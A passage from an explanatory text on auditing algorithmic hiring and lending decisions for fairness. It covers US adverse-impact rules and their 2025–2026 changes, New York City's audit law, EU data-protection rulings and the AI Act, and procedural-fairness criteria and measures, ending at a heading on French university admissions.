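The Guidelines compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. Read literally, they would have flagged Connecticut's overall promotion results for harming white candidates, who were promoted at 0.59 times the Black rate. But with only 48 Black candidates, a difference that size could fairly easily arise by chance (a standard two-sided test gives a probability of about 9%). Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap in the test results, where the corresponding probability is well under 1%.

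Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. A ratio above 0.80 may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. Of the three American Indian candidates who took Connecticut's test, two passed, a pass rate 0.84 times that of white candidates. If one more had failed, the ratio would have been 0.42. An auditor with so few candidates should collect results over a longer period before drawing a conclusion.

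A component with an adverse impact generally needs validation, which is evidence that it measures or predicts something important for the job. This evidence has to fit how the employer uses the score. Under the Guidelines, a study that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking. A hiring tool might reliably separate people who can do the work from those who cannot, without reliably predicting that someone who scores 91 will do better than someone who scores 88. If recruiters start at the top of the list, the employer also needs evidence that people with higher scores do the job better.

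### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how existing adverse-impact requirements could apply to AI selection tools. The commission removed it from its website in January 2025, and an executive order that April told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but neither step changed Title VII.

The Justice Department went further. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in June that the Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. It reasoned that nearly every hiring practice has some adverse impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will watch their racial totals and adjust decisions to improve them. One of its examples is New Haven's fire department, which had to either keep the results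 of a promotion exam and risk a disparate-impact suit or discard them because of the race of the people who had done well.

The Office believes disparate impact should only be used to reveal practices likely to involve intentional discrimination. This view would make all three steps of a claim harder for workers. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and tests would count as job-related unless shown to be irrational or arbitrary. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. The Office also objected to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study alone.

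Former agency leaders, in a reply summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions have allowed the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact to operate together. They also argue that the Office relied heavily on an opinion in the New Haven case that only Justice Scalia signed. The *Teal* majority poses a further difficulty for the Office because it said that intent was not at issue in that case, and the Office's guidance to federal agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

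The Office's worry about racial balancing seems to apply most strongly to the bottom-line policy. An employer who knows that agencies look only at totals can make up for a bad test by favouring one race later, as the appeals court thought Connecticut had done. Checking each component removes that incentive, although it may tempt the employer to adjust the test itself. Connecticut had apparently set its pass mark at 65 to reduce the gap between Black and white candidates.

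The agencies have since withdrawn from the Guidelines at different times. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July according to the law firm NT Lakis. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The Labor Department rescinded the contractor regulations that contained the Guidelines, effective 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor.

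The EEOC's version, which matters most to private employers, has taken longer. The National Law Review reports that the commission planned a final rescission for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In the latest reported step, the proposal had gone to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Yet DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that in June a White House office renewed clearance for the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029.

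An employer that stopped collecting stage-by-stage figures would take a risk, because applicants can still sue. Experts interviewed in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to continue their adverse-impact analysis and validation studies. The figures would be useful even under the Office's narrower reading of the law, because a worker would still have to show which practice caused the disparity.

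### New York City audits the tool

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates that it will use the tool.

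If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates selection-rate ratios for its output, with the most-selected group as the reference. If the tool only produces scores, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and works out what share of each group scored above it. The impact ratio is then

$$\frac{\text{share of the group above the median}}{\text{share of the highest-scoring group above the median}}.$$

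The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them come from the first group, the ratio of interview rates is 2/18, or 0.11. The published audit would be correct, but it would give no useful information about who got an interview.

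The law does not require the auditor to compare final decisions, check whether the tool misses qualified people, or test for differences by age or disability. Galdón-Clavell (2026) points out in *Applied and Filtered* that the audit also need not cover the wider organisational process around the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although it might lose a case under Title VII.

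Whether the law applies depends on how people use the tool. Under the city's rules, it applies only when the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a conclusion that someone reached from other factors. A recruiter who gives the score and a work sample equal weight can therefore take the tool outside the law. An outsider who sees only the tool cannot tell whether the employer should have commissioned an audit.

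This makes compliance hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%. Some of the other 373 may have used no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the definition, so a missing report does not prove a violation. Galdón-Clavell cites the same study as finding that 96% of the published audits reported passing impact ratios. Employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, so this figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

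The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The law has produced some public figures about tools, but readers can infer very little when an employer publishes none.

### When a score counts as a decision

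The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right appears to leave out decision support, because a person makes the final choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of that gap in December 2023, in a case about Germany's leading credit-scoring company, SCHUFA (C-634/21).

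A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase any that were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the bank, not SCHUFA, would have had to explain its reasoning to the applicant, but it could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

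Tajouri and Tsoukiàs observed that people often treat recommendations as decisions. The ruling gives that habit legal consequences where there is evidence of it. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score counts as a decision about its customers. If a second bank buys the same scores but often lends to low scorers after reading their bank statements, the score would probably remain only advice there. The scoring company's duties thus depend on how banks use its scores, which it may not know.

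Once a score counts as a decision, it is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case (C-203/22) in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how a change in her data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

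These are rights to a fair process at the scoring stage, and they do not require the scores to be equally accurate for every group.

### The AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. It classifies most systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. A system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. A tool that scores applicants on their personal characteristics would therefore be unlikely to be exempt.

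The provider has to manage risks, examine its training data for possible biases, ensure that the system keeps logs and give deployers instructions. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and disregard or reverse its output. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also follow the provider's instructions and tell affected people that it is using a high-risk system.

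For many of these systems, a person who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For example, a refused loan applicant would want to know whether the officer followed the score or had another reason. The deployer can answer only if it has recorded what the officer did. It may also need the provider's help, as Galdón-Clavell found at Barcelona's public employment agency, whose software supplier did not disclose how its matching worked.

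These duties cover more of the pipeline than New York's audit, but they are mostly procedural. The Act sets no ratio that recommendations or decisions must meet. Galdón-Clavell notes that EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold, although its separate equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact.

Most of this is not yet binding. Galdón-Clavell reports that the deadline for high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027 after a May 2026 agreement to simplify the rules.

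### How much the system has to contribute

Several of these laws apply only if the software has enough influence on the decision, and US states set different thresholds. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered a system whose output assists in making an important decision and can change the outcome. That would include most recommendations, even ones that officials often reject. The legislature later postponed the Act, so the 2024 wording is only an example of a broad definition, not a guide to Colorado employers' current duties.

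California's employment-discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, cover software that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making". The state's privacy regulations, whose rules on automated decisions businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can stay outside the privacy regulations' definition if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

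California's employment rules would cover the hiring tool in the running example. The privacy rules would also cover it unless recruiters analysed the applications. A recruiter who approved 200 recommendations in ten minutes would have the authority to change them but could hardly have analysed the applications.

A definition based on the final human choice can also miss earlier automated steps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) classifies recruitment systems on a finer scale that separates recommendations, final human decisions, automated intermediate decisions and automated final decisions. An auditor can use such a scale to list the software's automatic rejections separately from a recruiter's choices among the remaining applicants, whatever the employer calls the process.

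| Law | Stage it examines | Who has the duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, after *Teal* | The particular practice that excludes people | Employer | Workers need figures for each stage, which the employer usually holds |
| Uniform Guidelines (EEOC rescission pending) | The whole process, then its components if the total shows adverse impact | Employer | A balanced total can hide an unfair component |
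| New York City's Local Law 144 | The tool's selections or scores | Employer or employment agency | No check of final decisions, age or disability, and no pass mark |
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | An automated decision, including a score that others draw strongly on | Whoever makes the decision or produces such a score | No routine comparison of groups |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | The system's design and the way people use it | Provider and deployer | No numerical standard for recommendations or decisions |
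| Colorado's AI Act (2024 text, later postponed) | A system that assists in a decision and could alter it | Developer and deployer | No numerical standard for group results |
| California's employment rules | Software that makes or facilitates an employment decision | Employer | No compulsory bias audit |
| California's privacy rules (automated decisions from January 2027) | Important decisions without meaningful human involvement | Business that uses the technology | Advice that a person properly reviews falls outside |

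## Checking the procedure against stated rules

An auditor tests a claim about the process by examining how an organisation handled its cases, regardless of the outcomes. She reads the written rules, checks whether staff followed them, and looks for opportunities that only some people had. At the bank where only city customers could check their files before scoring, she would find the fault even in a year when it changed nobody's result.

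### When a fair procedure guarantees a fair result

How much a process audit can prove about results depends on the kind of procedure. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In perfect procedural justice, people have a separate standard for a fair result and a procedure that is sure to meet it. For example, if a fair division of a cake means equal slices, the procedure can be that the person who cuts the cake takes the last slice, so she cuts as evenly as she can.

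Imperfect procedural justice also has a separate standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but a court can follow every rule and convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no separate standard. If people bet on a series of fair coin tosses, their winnings and losses are fair because the tosses were fair.

Only a pure procedure makes its result fair simply by being fair. A perfect procedure also guarantees a fair result, but someone must first establish that it always meets a separate standard for fair results. Loans, bail and hiring mostly resemble a trial, since there is a fact to get right and a careful decision-maker can still get it wrong. A loan applicant, for example, either would or would not repay, and a careful officer can misjudge which. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, likewise decline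 to treat algorithmic procedures as necessarily pure. So a bank that passes a process audit still has to show that its recommendations and decisions were fair.

Parts of a process can be pure procedural justice, where a result is fair because a fair procedure produced it. For example, an employer with 30 equally good candidates for ten interviews could draw lots. The employer would actually have to hold the draw, since, as Rawls pointed out, a result is not fair just because a fair procedure could have led to it. The auditor would therefore want a record of the draw as well as the ten names.

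### Six rules and the records that test them

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, defines each one and treats them as standards people might use to judge their own experiences. An auditor can also use them to check an organisation's records, much as Behson and Koppl (2013) did for forensic laboratories in *Using Procedural Justice to Understand, Explain, and Prevent Decision-Making Errors*.

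| Rule | Check | Records | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Send the same file to two officers separately | Both decisions and the reasons | Frequent disagreement, or more of it about one group |
| Bias suppression | Look for conflicts of interest and irrelevant information | Declarations of interest, pay rules, what the officer saw | An officer gains from one result, or sees facts that should not matter |
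| Accuracy | Compare a sample of files with the original documents | Originals, values entered, corrections | More errors, or more harmful errors, in one group's files |
| Correctability | Follow refusals through to appeal | Notices, appeals, reversals, dates | Wrong refusals that nobody reverses |
| Representativeness | Compare the people consulted with the people affected | Invitations, minutes, later changes to the process | No say for a group that bears the consequences |
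| Ethicality | Compare the inputs in use with those the rules bar | List of inputs for each version of the system | A barred input, or a close substitute |

Even specialists can fail the consistency check. Behson and Koppl report a reversal rate of 12% among fingerprint examiners who judged the same evidence at two different times. In another experiment, 17 DNA analysts examined evidence without background information about the case. Twelve thought it excluded the suspects, four found it inconclusive, and one thought it implicated a suspect. There is little reason to expect more agreement about whether a job applicant has "good communication skills".

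Raw agreement can overstate how consistent officers are, because some agreement happens by chance. If two officers each approve 80% of files at random, they will agree on 68% of them, because both will approve 64% and both will refuse 4%. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance by 12 percentage points out of a possible 32. That fraction, about 0.38, is Cohen's kappa.

Some disagreement is to be expected when people have discretion. Tyler cites an argument from sentencing research that magistrates can fit a punishment to the individual only if they are free to give different sentences for the same crime. Even perfect consistency doesn't show that decisions are good, since an officer who refuses every rural applicant is perfectly consistent. Software usually gives identical files identical scores, so this check matters mainly for the people who work with it and for files that the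 organisation scored both before and after retraining the model.

To check bias suppression, the auditor asks who employs and pays the officers, and what the officers know about a case. Behson and Koppl cite a National Academies study that found that law-enforcement agencies run most American forensic laboratories. They also describe lab notes in which an examiner recorded that the suspect was a gang member who kept escaping punishment, and that a detective wanted DNA to connect him to the scene. Such information doesn't help an examiner compare DNA profiles, and the usual remedy is masking, or withholding it until the examiner has reached a conclusion. Britain's benefits department did something similar when it hid the risk rating from the employees who review advance requests.

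Tyler defines the accuracy rule as the ability of a procedure to produce decisions of objectively high quality, so testing the process also means judging its outcome. Behson and Koppl require decision-makers to use correct, verifiable information. This narrower version suits an auditor who wants to assess process and outcome separately. An FBI audit of Houston's crime laboratory found that a leaking roof dripped on evidence, instruments were badly calibrated and technicians took few notes. A comparable failure in a bank might be a clerk misreading a digit on a payslip.

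If the auditor checks the incomes in 200 city files and 200 rural files against the applicants' payslips, she might find 4 errors in the city files (2%) and 14 in the rural ones (7%). She should also check whether the errors overstate income, which helps the applicant, or understate it, which hurts. If she finds no errors in 100 files, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

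Reversal rates are easy to misread. A low rate could mean that the original decisions were good, or that the appeal panel approves whatever it receives. Equal rates can hide unequal access:

| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 20 |
| Reversals | 40 | 8 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 40% | 40% |
| Reversals as a share of refusals | 4.0% | 0.8% |

The panel treats city and rural appeals alike, but it corrects five times as many city refusals as rural ones. Perhaps the bank made fewer mistakes about rural applicants, or perhaps its letters to them did not mention the right to appeal. To find out, the auditor can ask a fresh officer to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

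Representativeness can mean that an applicant has a chance to present her evidence, or that she has some control over the decision itself. Tyler finds Leventhal ambiguous about which he meant, so a claim of representativeness should specify one. Applicants can also take part in designing the process. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), participants discussed how Kiva, a website where people fund small loans, should present those loans. It could put loans about to run out of time first, or let lenders sort the list. Much of the discussion concerned the lenders' freedom to choose. A borrower whose request sits at the bottom of the list might care more about being seen, so the auditor should record whether each participant came from the lenders' or the borrowers' side.

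Ethicality is the vaguest of the six, because it requires a process to meet general standards of fairness and morality. The auditor can check this only if someone has written those standards down beforehand. They might forbid staff to obtain information by deception, or the software to use race.

Good results on one rule do not make up for bad results on another. An officer with no conflict of interest will still make bad decisions if the income figures he uses are wrong. The auditor should therefore report the six results separately.

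In the running hiring example, the employer claimed that every applicant had the same chance to correct the form and that recruiters applied the same written criteria to everyone. The form's log shows that all 2,000 applicants could make corrections until the deadline, and that 62 people in group A and 58 in group B did so. The auditor then takes 100 applications from each group, removes the original recruiter's decision but leaves the tool's recommendation, and has a second recruiter decide each application again. The two recruiters agree on 89 applications in group A and 88 in group B. In each group, the second recruiter is more lenient in about half of the disagreements, and the written reasons cite the agreed criteria.

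This supports the process claim, but it would not reveal a prejudice the recruiters share or a shared habit of following the tool. The claim is also narrower than Leventhal's list, because it does not cover appeals after a rejection or consultation about the criteria.

### Removing a protected attribute

Many organisations forbid their software to use a protected attribute such as race or sex. An auditor can easily check whether the software follows this rule, but following it may change very little. Suppose a bank's software uses group membership and recommends approving 65 of 100 applicants in group A and 35 of 100 in group B. The bank deletes the group field and retrains the model, which now relies more heavily on the applicant's district. It recommends approving 75% of applicants from the north of the city and 25% of those from the south, whatever their group.

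| | North: recommended / applicants | South: recommended / applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 / 80 | 5 / 20 | 65 / 100 |
| Group B | 15 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 35 / 100 |

The bank has obeyed its rule, and within each district it selects the two groups at equal rates. The overall selection-rate ratio is still 35/65, or 0.54, because most of group B lives in the south. Deleting the field has not removed this gap, which may or may not be unfair, depending partly on how likely people in each district are to repay.

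An auditor can search for such substitutes. *FairSight* (Ahn and Lin, 2019) presents a tool that checks, among other things, how closely each input correlates with the protected attribute. But checking inputs one at a time can miss combinations. A job title and a postcode might each reveal little about someone's group but a good deal together.

### Asking people which inputs are fair

An early technical measure of process fairness replaced the list of barred inputs with a survey. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, defined a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its inputs fair to use. If $U$ is everyone in the survey and $U_f$ is the set of people who accept input $f$, the score for a set of inputs $F$ is

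$$\frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}.$$

Suppose eight out of ten people accept income as an input and eight accept district as one. If the same two people object to both, the score is 0.8. If four different people object, it falls to 0.6. Under this definition, adding an input cannot raise the score.

The researchers produced two further versions of the score by also asking whether each input would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk. For each input, they collected answers from 200 American workers on an online task platform. In the questions about predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data, respondents were most willing to accept the current charge and prior offences, less willing to accept a juvenile record, and least willing to accept age, sex and race. Very conservative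 respondents rated the inputs as fairer than very liberal ones did, so the score depends on whom the auditor asks, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not claim that online workers were the right people to ask.

They then trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine inputs. Models with high process scores also had similar error rates for white and non-white defendants, but they predicted less accurately. Adding age improved accuracy sharply, although many respondents thought it unfair to use. High process scores and similar error rates occurred together partly by luck, because the inputs that people accepted happened to have little connection with race in these data. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that this may not happen where accepted inputs correlate with a sensitive attribute. The bank's new model could get a high process score if most people thought it fair to consider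 an applicant's district.

The measure also doesn't account for how a model uses its inputs. Two models could use the same nine facts and receive the same score, even if one gave a prior offence twice as much weight for Black defendants.

### Comparing a model's reasons

Later measures try to detect that kind of difference. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, ask whether a model treats similar people from two groups for similar reasons. Their test has three steps:

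1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar person in the other group for each of them. Repeat this in the other direction, to get 100 pairs.
2. For each person, estimate how far each input pushed the model's prediction up or down. Researchers call these estimates feature attributions.
3. Measure the difference between the two groups' attributions, then shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

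The score is the resulting probability. A score of 0.05 or less means the model fails, and a score near 1 means the test found no sign of different reasoning.

A model can pass the procedural check and still produce unequal results, as Wang and colleagues found with the COMPAS data. They trained one model in the ordinary way, with race among its inputs. It passed with a score of 0.619, although its predicted reoffending rates for African-American defendants and for others differed by 23.9 percentage points. They trained another model without race, using only three inputs that were weakly correlated with it. That model scored a perfect 1.000, but the gap narrowed by only about a quarter, to 18.2 points, still well above the 10-point limit they used for outcomes.

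A model can also fail a test of process fairness but pass one of outcome fairness. On the Adult data set, one model's predictions went up for men and down for women because of their sex. Its process-fairness score was 0.012, a clear failure. Its equal-opportunity gap was 9.9 points, just inside the limit, though it failed on the simple difference in prediction rates. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes from this work that the two kinds of fairness are independent. That is right if it means that each can occur without the other, but Wang and colleagues found that the two agreed in many cases.

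A small sample can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. With too few pairs, the test can miss unfair reasoning because almost any difference could be chance. With too few people to choose from, the "similar" pairs are not very similar, so their reasons differ even if the model is fair. On a set of German credit records, a model that the researchers had designed to be fair scored 0.525 when they looked for pairs among 200 people and 0.708 when they searched all 1,000. They recommend drawing the pairs from at least 1,000 cases, which many employers will not have. Because the score is a probability, it does not measure how large a difference in reasoning is.

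The bank's model would pass this test, because two applicants from the same district with the same income get the same score for the same reasons, whichever group they belong to. The test only compares applicants who match on district and income, so it misses a disparity that arises because the groups live in different places.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, compare reasons by explaining one person's score twice, each time relative to the average member of one group who had the same true outcome. For a loan applicant who repaid, the comparisons would be with the average repayer in group A and the average repayer in group B. If the two explanations differ, they conclude that the model's reasoning depends on group context. They also train the model to keep the two explanations close together.

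It is not obvious that this measures unequal treatment. In a model that just adds up weighted inputs, the contribution of input $j$ is

$$w_j\,(x_j - b_j),$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $x_j$ is the applicant's value and $b_j$ is the group average. Suppose income and experience both have a weight of 1, and an applicant has 5 units of each. The average repayer has 3 units of income and 4 of experience in group A, and 4 and 3 in group B. Relative to group A, income contributes 2 and experience 1. Relative to group B, income contributes 1 and experience 2. The explanations differ, although the model has one set of weights and applies it to everyone.

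The method seems to detect reliance on inputs in which the groups typically differ, so it is useful for finding substitutes. It would probably flag the bank's use of district, which the matched pairs miss. But it requires each person's true outcome, which the bank doesn't have for the people it refused.

Attributions can also mislead. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered a model so that a sensitive input appeared unimportant, though the model remained unfair. None of these measures covers the clerk who typed in the income or the panel that hears appeals, so a good score supports a claim only about the model's reasoning, which is one part of the process.

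### When an impartial procedure repeats an injustice

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that a procedure can apply the same accurate rule to everyone and still be procedurally unjust. They start from the widely accepted principle that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, and ask who decides which cases are alike.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach give the example of an American mortgage lender whose software predicts defaults accurately and does not use protected attributes. Applicant A is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district with poor schools and few amenities, where lenders once refused loans to Black residents, a practice known as redlining. D has had no such disadvantage. All four are in fact high credit risks, so the software recommends the same treatment for all of them. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach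 think this wrongly treats the four cases as alike, because unjust social conditions help explain why A, B and C are high risks but not why D is.

They make three criticisms of barring protected inputs:

- *Substitutes:* other facts can stand in for the barred ones, and not always obvious ones. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature can reveal past redlining, because such districts tend to have more paving and fewer trees.
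- *The goal itself:* neutral treatment of people who start from unjustly unequal positions tends to preserve the inequality.
- *Lost information:* if nobody records race or gender, nobody can tell how much they affect the results.

A bank can partly address the last of these by giving group data to the auditor while keeping it from the model and the loan officers. The benefits department's own audit was weakened because too few claimants had answered its equality questions, and a rule about the model's inputs would not have fixed that.

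Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want officials to treat a score as the start of their deliberation. Before refusing B, an officer should consider other options, such as a different rate or conditions, ask how much a refusal would hurt B, and examine her own biases. If she is reasonably certain that injustice has made B's case relevantly different, she should offer B more lenient terms. If she is unsure, she should give B the benefit of the doubt while she gathers more information.

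One objection is that this would paralyse a busy office. One reply is that large-scale injustice is worse than delay, and that an officer can suspend judgement and still act, for example by approving more loans or keeping a refusal open to revision. That seems reasonable for a mortgage, but less so for an emergency payment, where a few days of deliberation could do real harm.

A more serious difficulty is that the officials who deliberate may be biased. The defence of caution rests partly on the claim that their biases are more likely to match existing injustice than to oppose it, which is also a reason not to give them more discretion. One officer might excuse A's employment gaps while another counts them against her, and D could fairly ask why he pays more than A for the same risk when the bank never announced a policy of charging them differently.

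Written criteria could partly address this worry. The bank could tell officers to disregard gaps an applicant spent caring for a child, publish the rule, and send A's file to two officers to see whether both apply it. A would still be more likely to default, so this would not settle who should bear the expected loss. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws or institutions may often work better than changing the algorithm. Affordable childcare, for example, would help A more directly than a lenient loan officer would.

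The dispute is partly about vocabulary. Proponents of the broader usage count the whole sequence as the procedure, including the official's response to the score, and they allow that a sceptic could accept their practical conclusions without calling them requirements of procedural justice. An auditor has a reason to prefer the narrower usage. If "fair process" also required the process to reduce social injustice, the bank could not tell from a failed audit whether its clerks had mistyped incomes or its lending policy had ignored redlining. A pass shows less under the narrower usage, however, because the auditor can report that the lender applied its criteria impartially to A, B, C and D, but not that those criteria were just.

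## Finding out whether affected people accept the process

A lender can apply its criteria impartially to every mortgage applicant, and a couple it refuses may still be convinced that the process was unfair. An auditor can't learn what the couple think from the lender's records, so she has to ask them. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* proposes that a fair system should pass two tests: formal checks along the whole pipeline, and the judgment of the people subject to its decisions. The two tests can give different results because people judge a system by their own idea of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong.

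### Comparing yourself with others

Tajouri and Tsoukiàs define acceptance through the comparisons people make. Many fairness measures require an organisation to treat similar people similarly but leave the organisation to decide who is similar. In their definition, each person decides for herself:

1. Person $x$ rates how similar every other person $z$ is to her, from 0 to 1. This rating is $sim_x(x,z)$.
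2. Everyone she rates at or above a threshold $\delta$ belongs to her set of similar others, $S_x = \{z : sim_x(x,z) \geq \delta\}$.
3. A second measure, $T$, runs from 0 to 1 and compares the system's results for two people. If $M(x)$ is the result for $x$, she considers her treatment fair when $T(M(x), M(y)) > \epsilon$ for every $y$ in $S_x$.
4. The process is fair if every person considers her own treatment fair.

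The ratings need not be symmetric. In Tajouri and Tsoukiàs's example, Alice and Bob have similar qualifications and both ask for a raise. Alice is a black woman from a privileged background, and Bob is a white man who worked his way through a less prestigious school. Alice may think they are alike while Bob disagrees. If only Bob gets the raise, Alice has a complaint, but her result doesn't affect whether Bob thinks he was treated fairly.

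Three invented loan applicants show how the definition works. Each row contains one person's ratings. The threshold $\delta$ is 0.7, and $T$ is 1 if two people get the same recommendation and 0 otherwise.

| Who is rating | Ana | Ben | Carla | Recommendation | Own treatment fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Refuse | No |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve | Yes |
| Carla | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | Approve | Yes |

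Ana thinks Ben is like her, and the software recommended a loan only for him. Ben and Carla are satisfied, but Ana's view alone makes the process unfair. It would be just as unfair if she were the only objector among 10,000 applicants.

Suppose the bank can afford exactly two loans. If it approves Ana and Ben, Ben's treatment is unfair by his own comparison, because he thinks Carla is like him and she gets nothing. If it approves Ana and Carla, Ana and Ben each get a different result from someone they consider similar. The bank can pass this fairness test by refusing all three people, but not by approving any two of them.

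It seems odd to count Ben as unfairly treated when he has his loan. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs mention a related idea from research on fair division called envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. If people could object only when a similar person did better, the bank could approve Ana and Ben, since Carla thinks neither of them is like her.

Tajouri and Tsoukiàs also offer a weaker version, which compares each person's response with the majority response in her set. The set includes the person herself, and a tie counts as a refusal. Ana's set contains one approval and one refusal (her own), so the tie counts as a refusal and matches her response. The original recommendations now pass, although Ana would probably not be satisfied.

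Collecting the ratings would be hard too. In the hiring example, 2,000 applicants would have to make almost four million comparisons. Applicants could also claim to resemble only successful people. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs suggest grouping people from a sample. To make manipulation harder, they also suggest considering who else rates a person as similar.

They call this a definition of a fair process, but the formula compares the system's results. Under their other definition, which concerns the process more directly, a process is fair if explanations of how the organisation conducted it convince everyone. For example, the employer might tell Alice that Bob had brought in a large client and that their contracts reward this. The process is fair to both of them if she accepts that, but unfair if she has a counter-argument that the employer can't answer.

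### Explaining a decision and justifying it

The employer's answer to Alice serves as both an explanation and a justification, which *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. An explanation describes how the organisation reached the decision, and it succeeds if the recipient understands. A justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable, and it succeeds if the recipient considers the decision legitimate, even when it goes against her.

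A bank explains a refusal when it tells an applicant that her income is too low to cover the instalments safely. She may understand this and still ask who chose the income threshold. The bank starts to justify the refusal when it tells her that the threshold comes from repayment statistics and rules meant to keep people from taking on debts they can't afford. European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit requirement for a justification in the GDPR or the AI Act.

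They describe four models of each, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's types of social action and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman's account of argument.

| Model | An explanation describes | A justification appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the algorithm works | Sound science and engineering |
| Norm-oriented | The legal or moral norms that shaped the design | A norm that the result satisfies |
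| Expressive | The designers' motives and values | Values that the recipient shares |
| Communicative | The process, through discussion that helps the recipient understand | The best arguments, through discussion that the recipient can challenge |

A norm-oriented justification may appeal to a norm that nobody considered when designing the system. This makes it easier to find a convincing reason, but the reason may not be the one that produced the decision.

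### French university admissions

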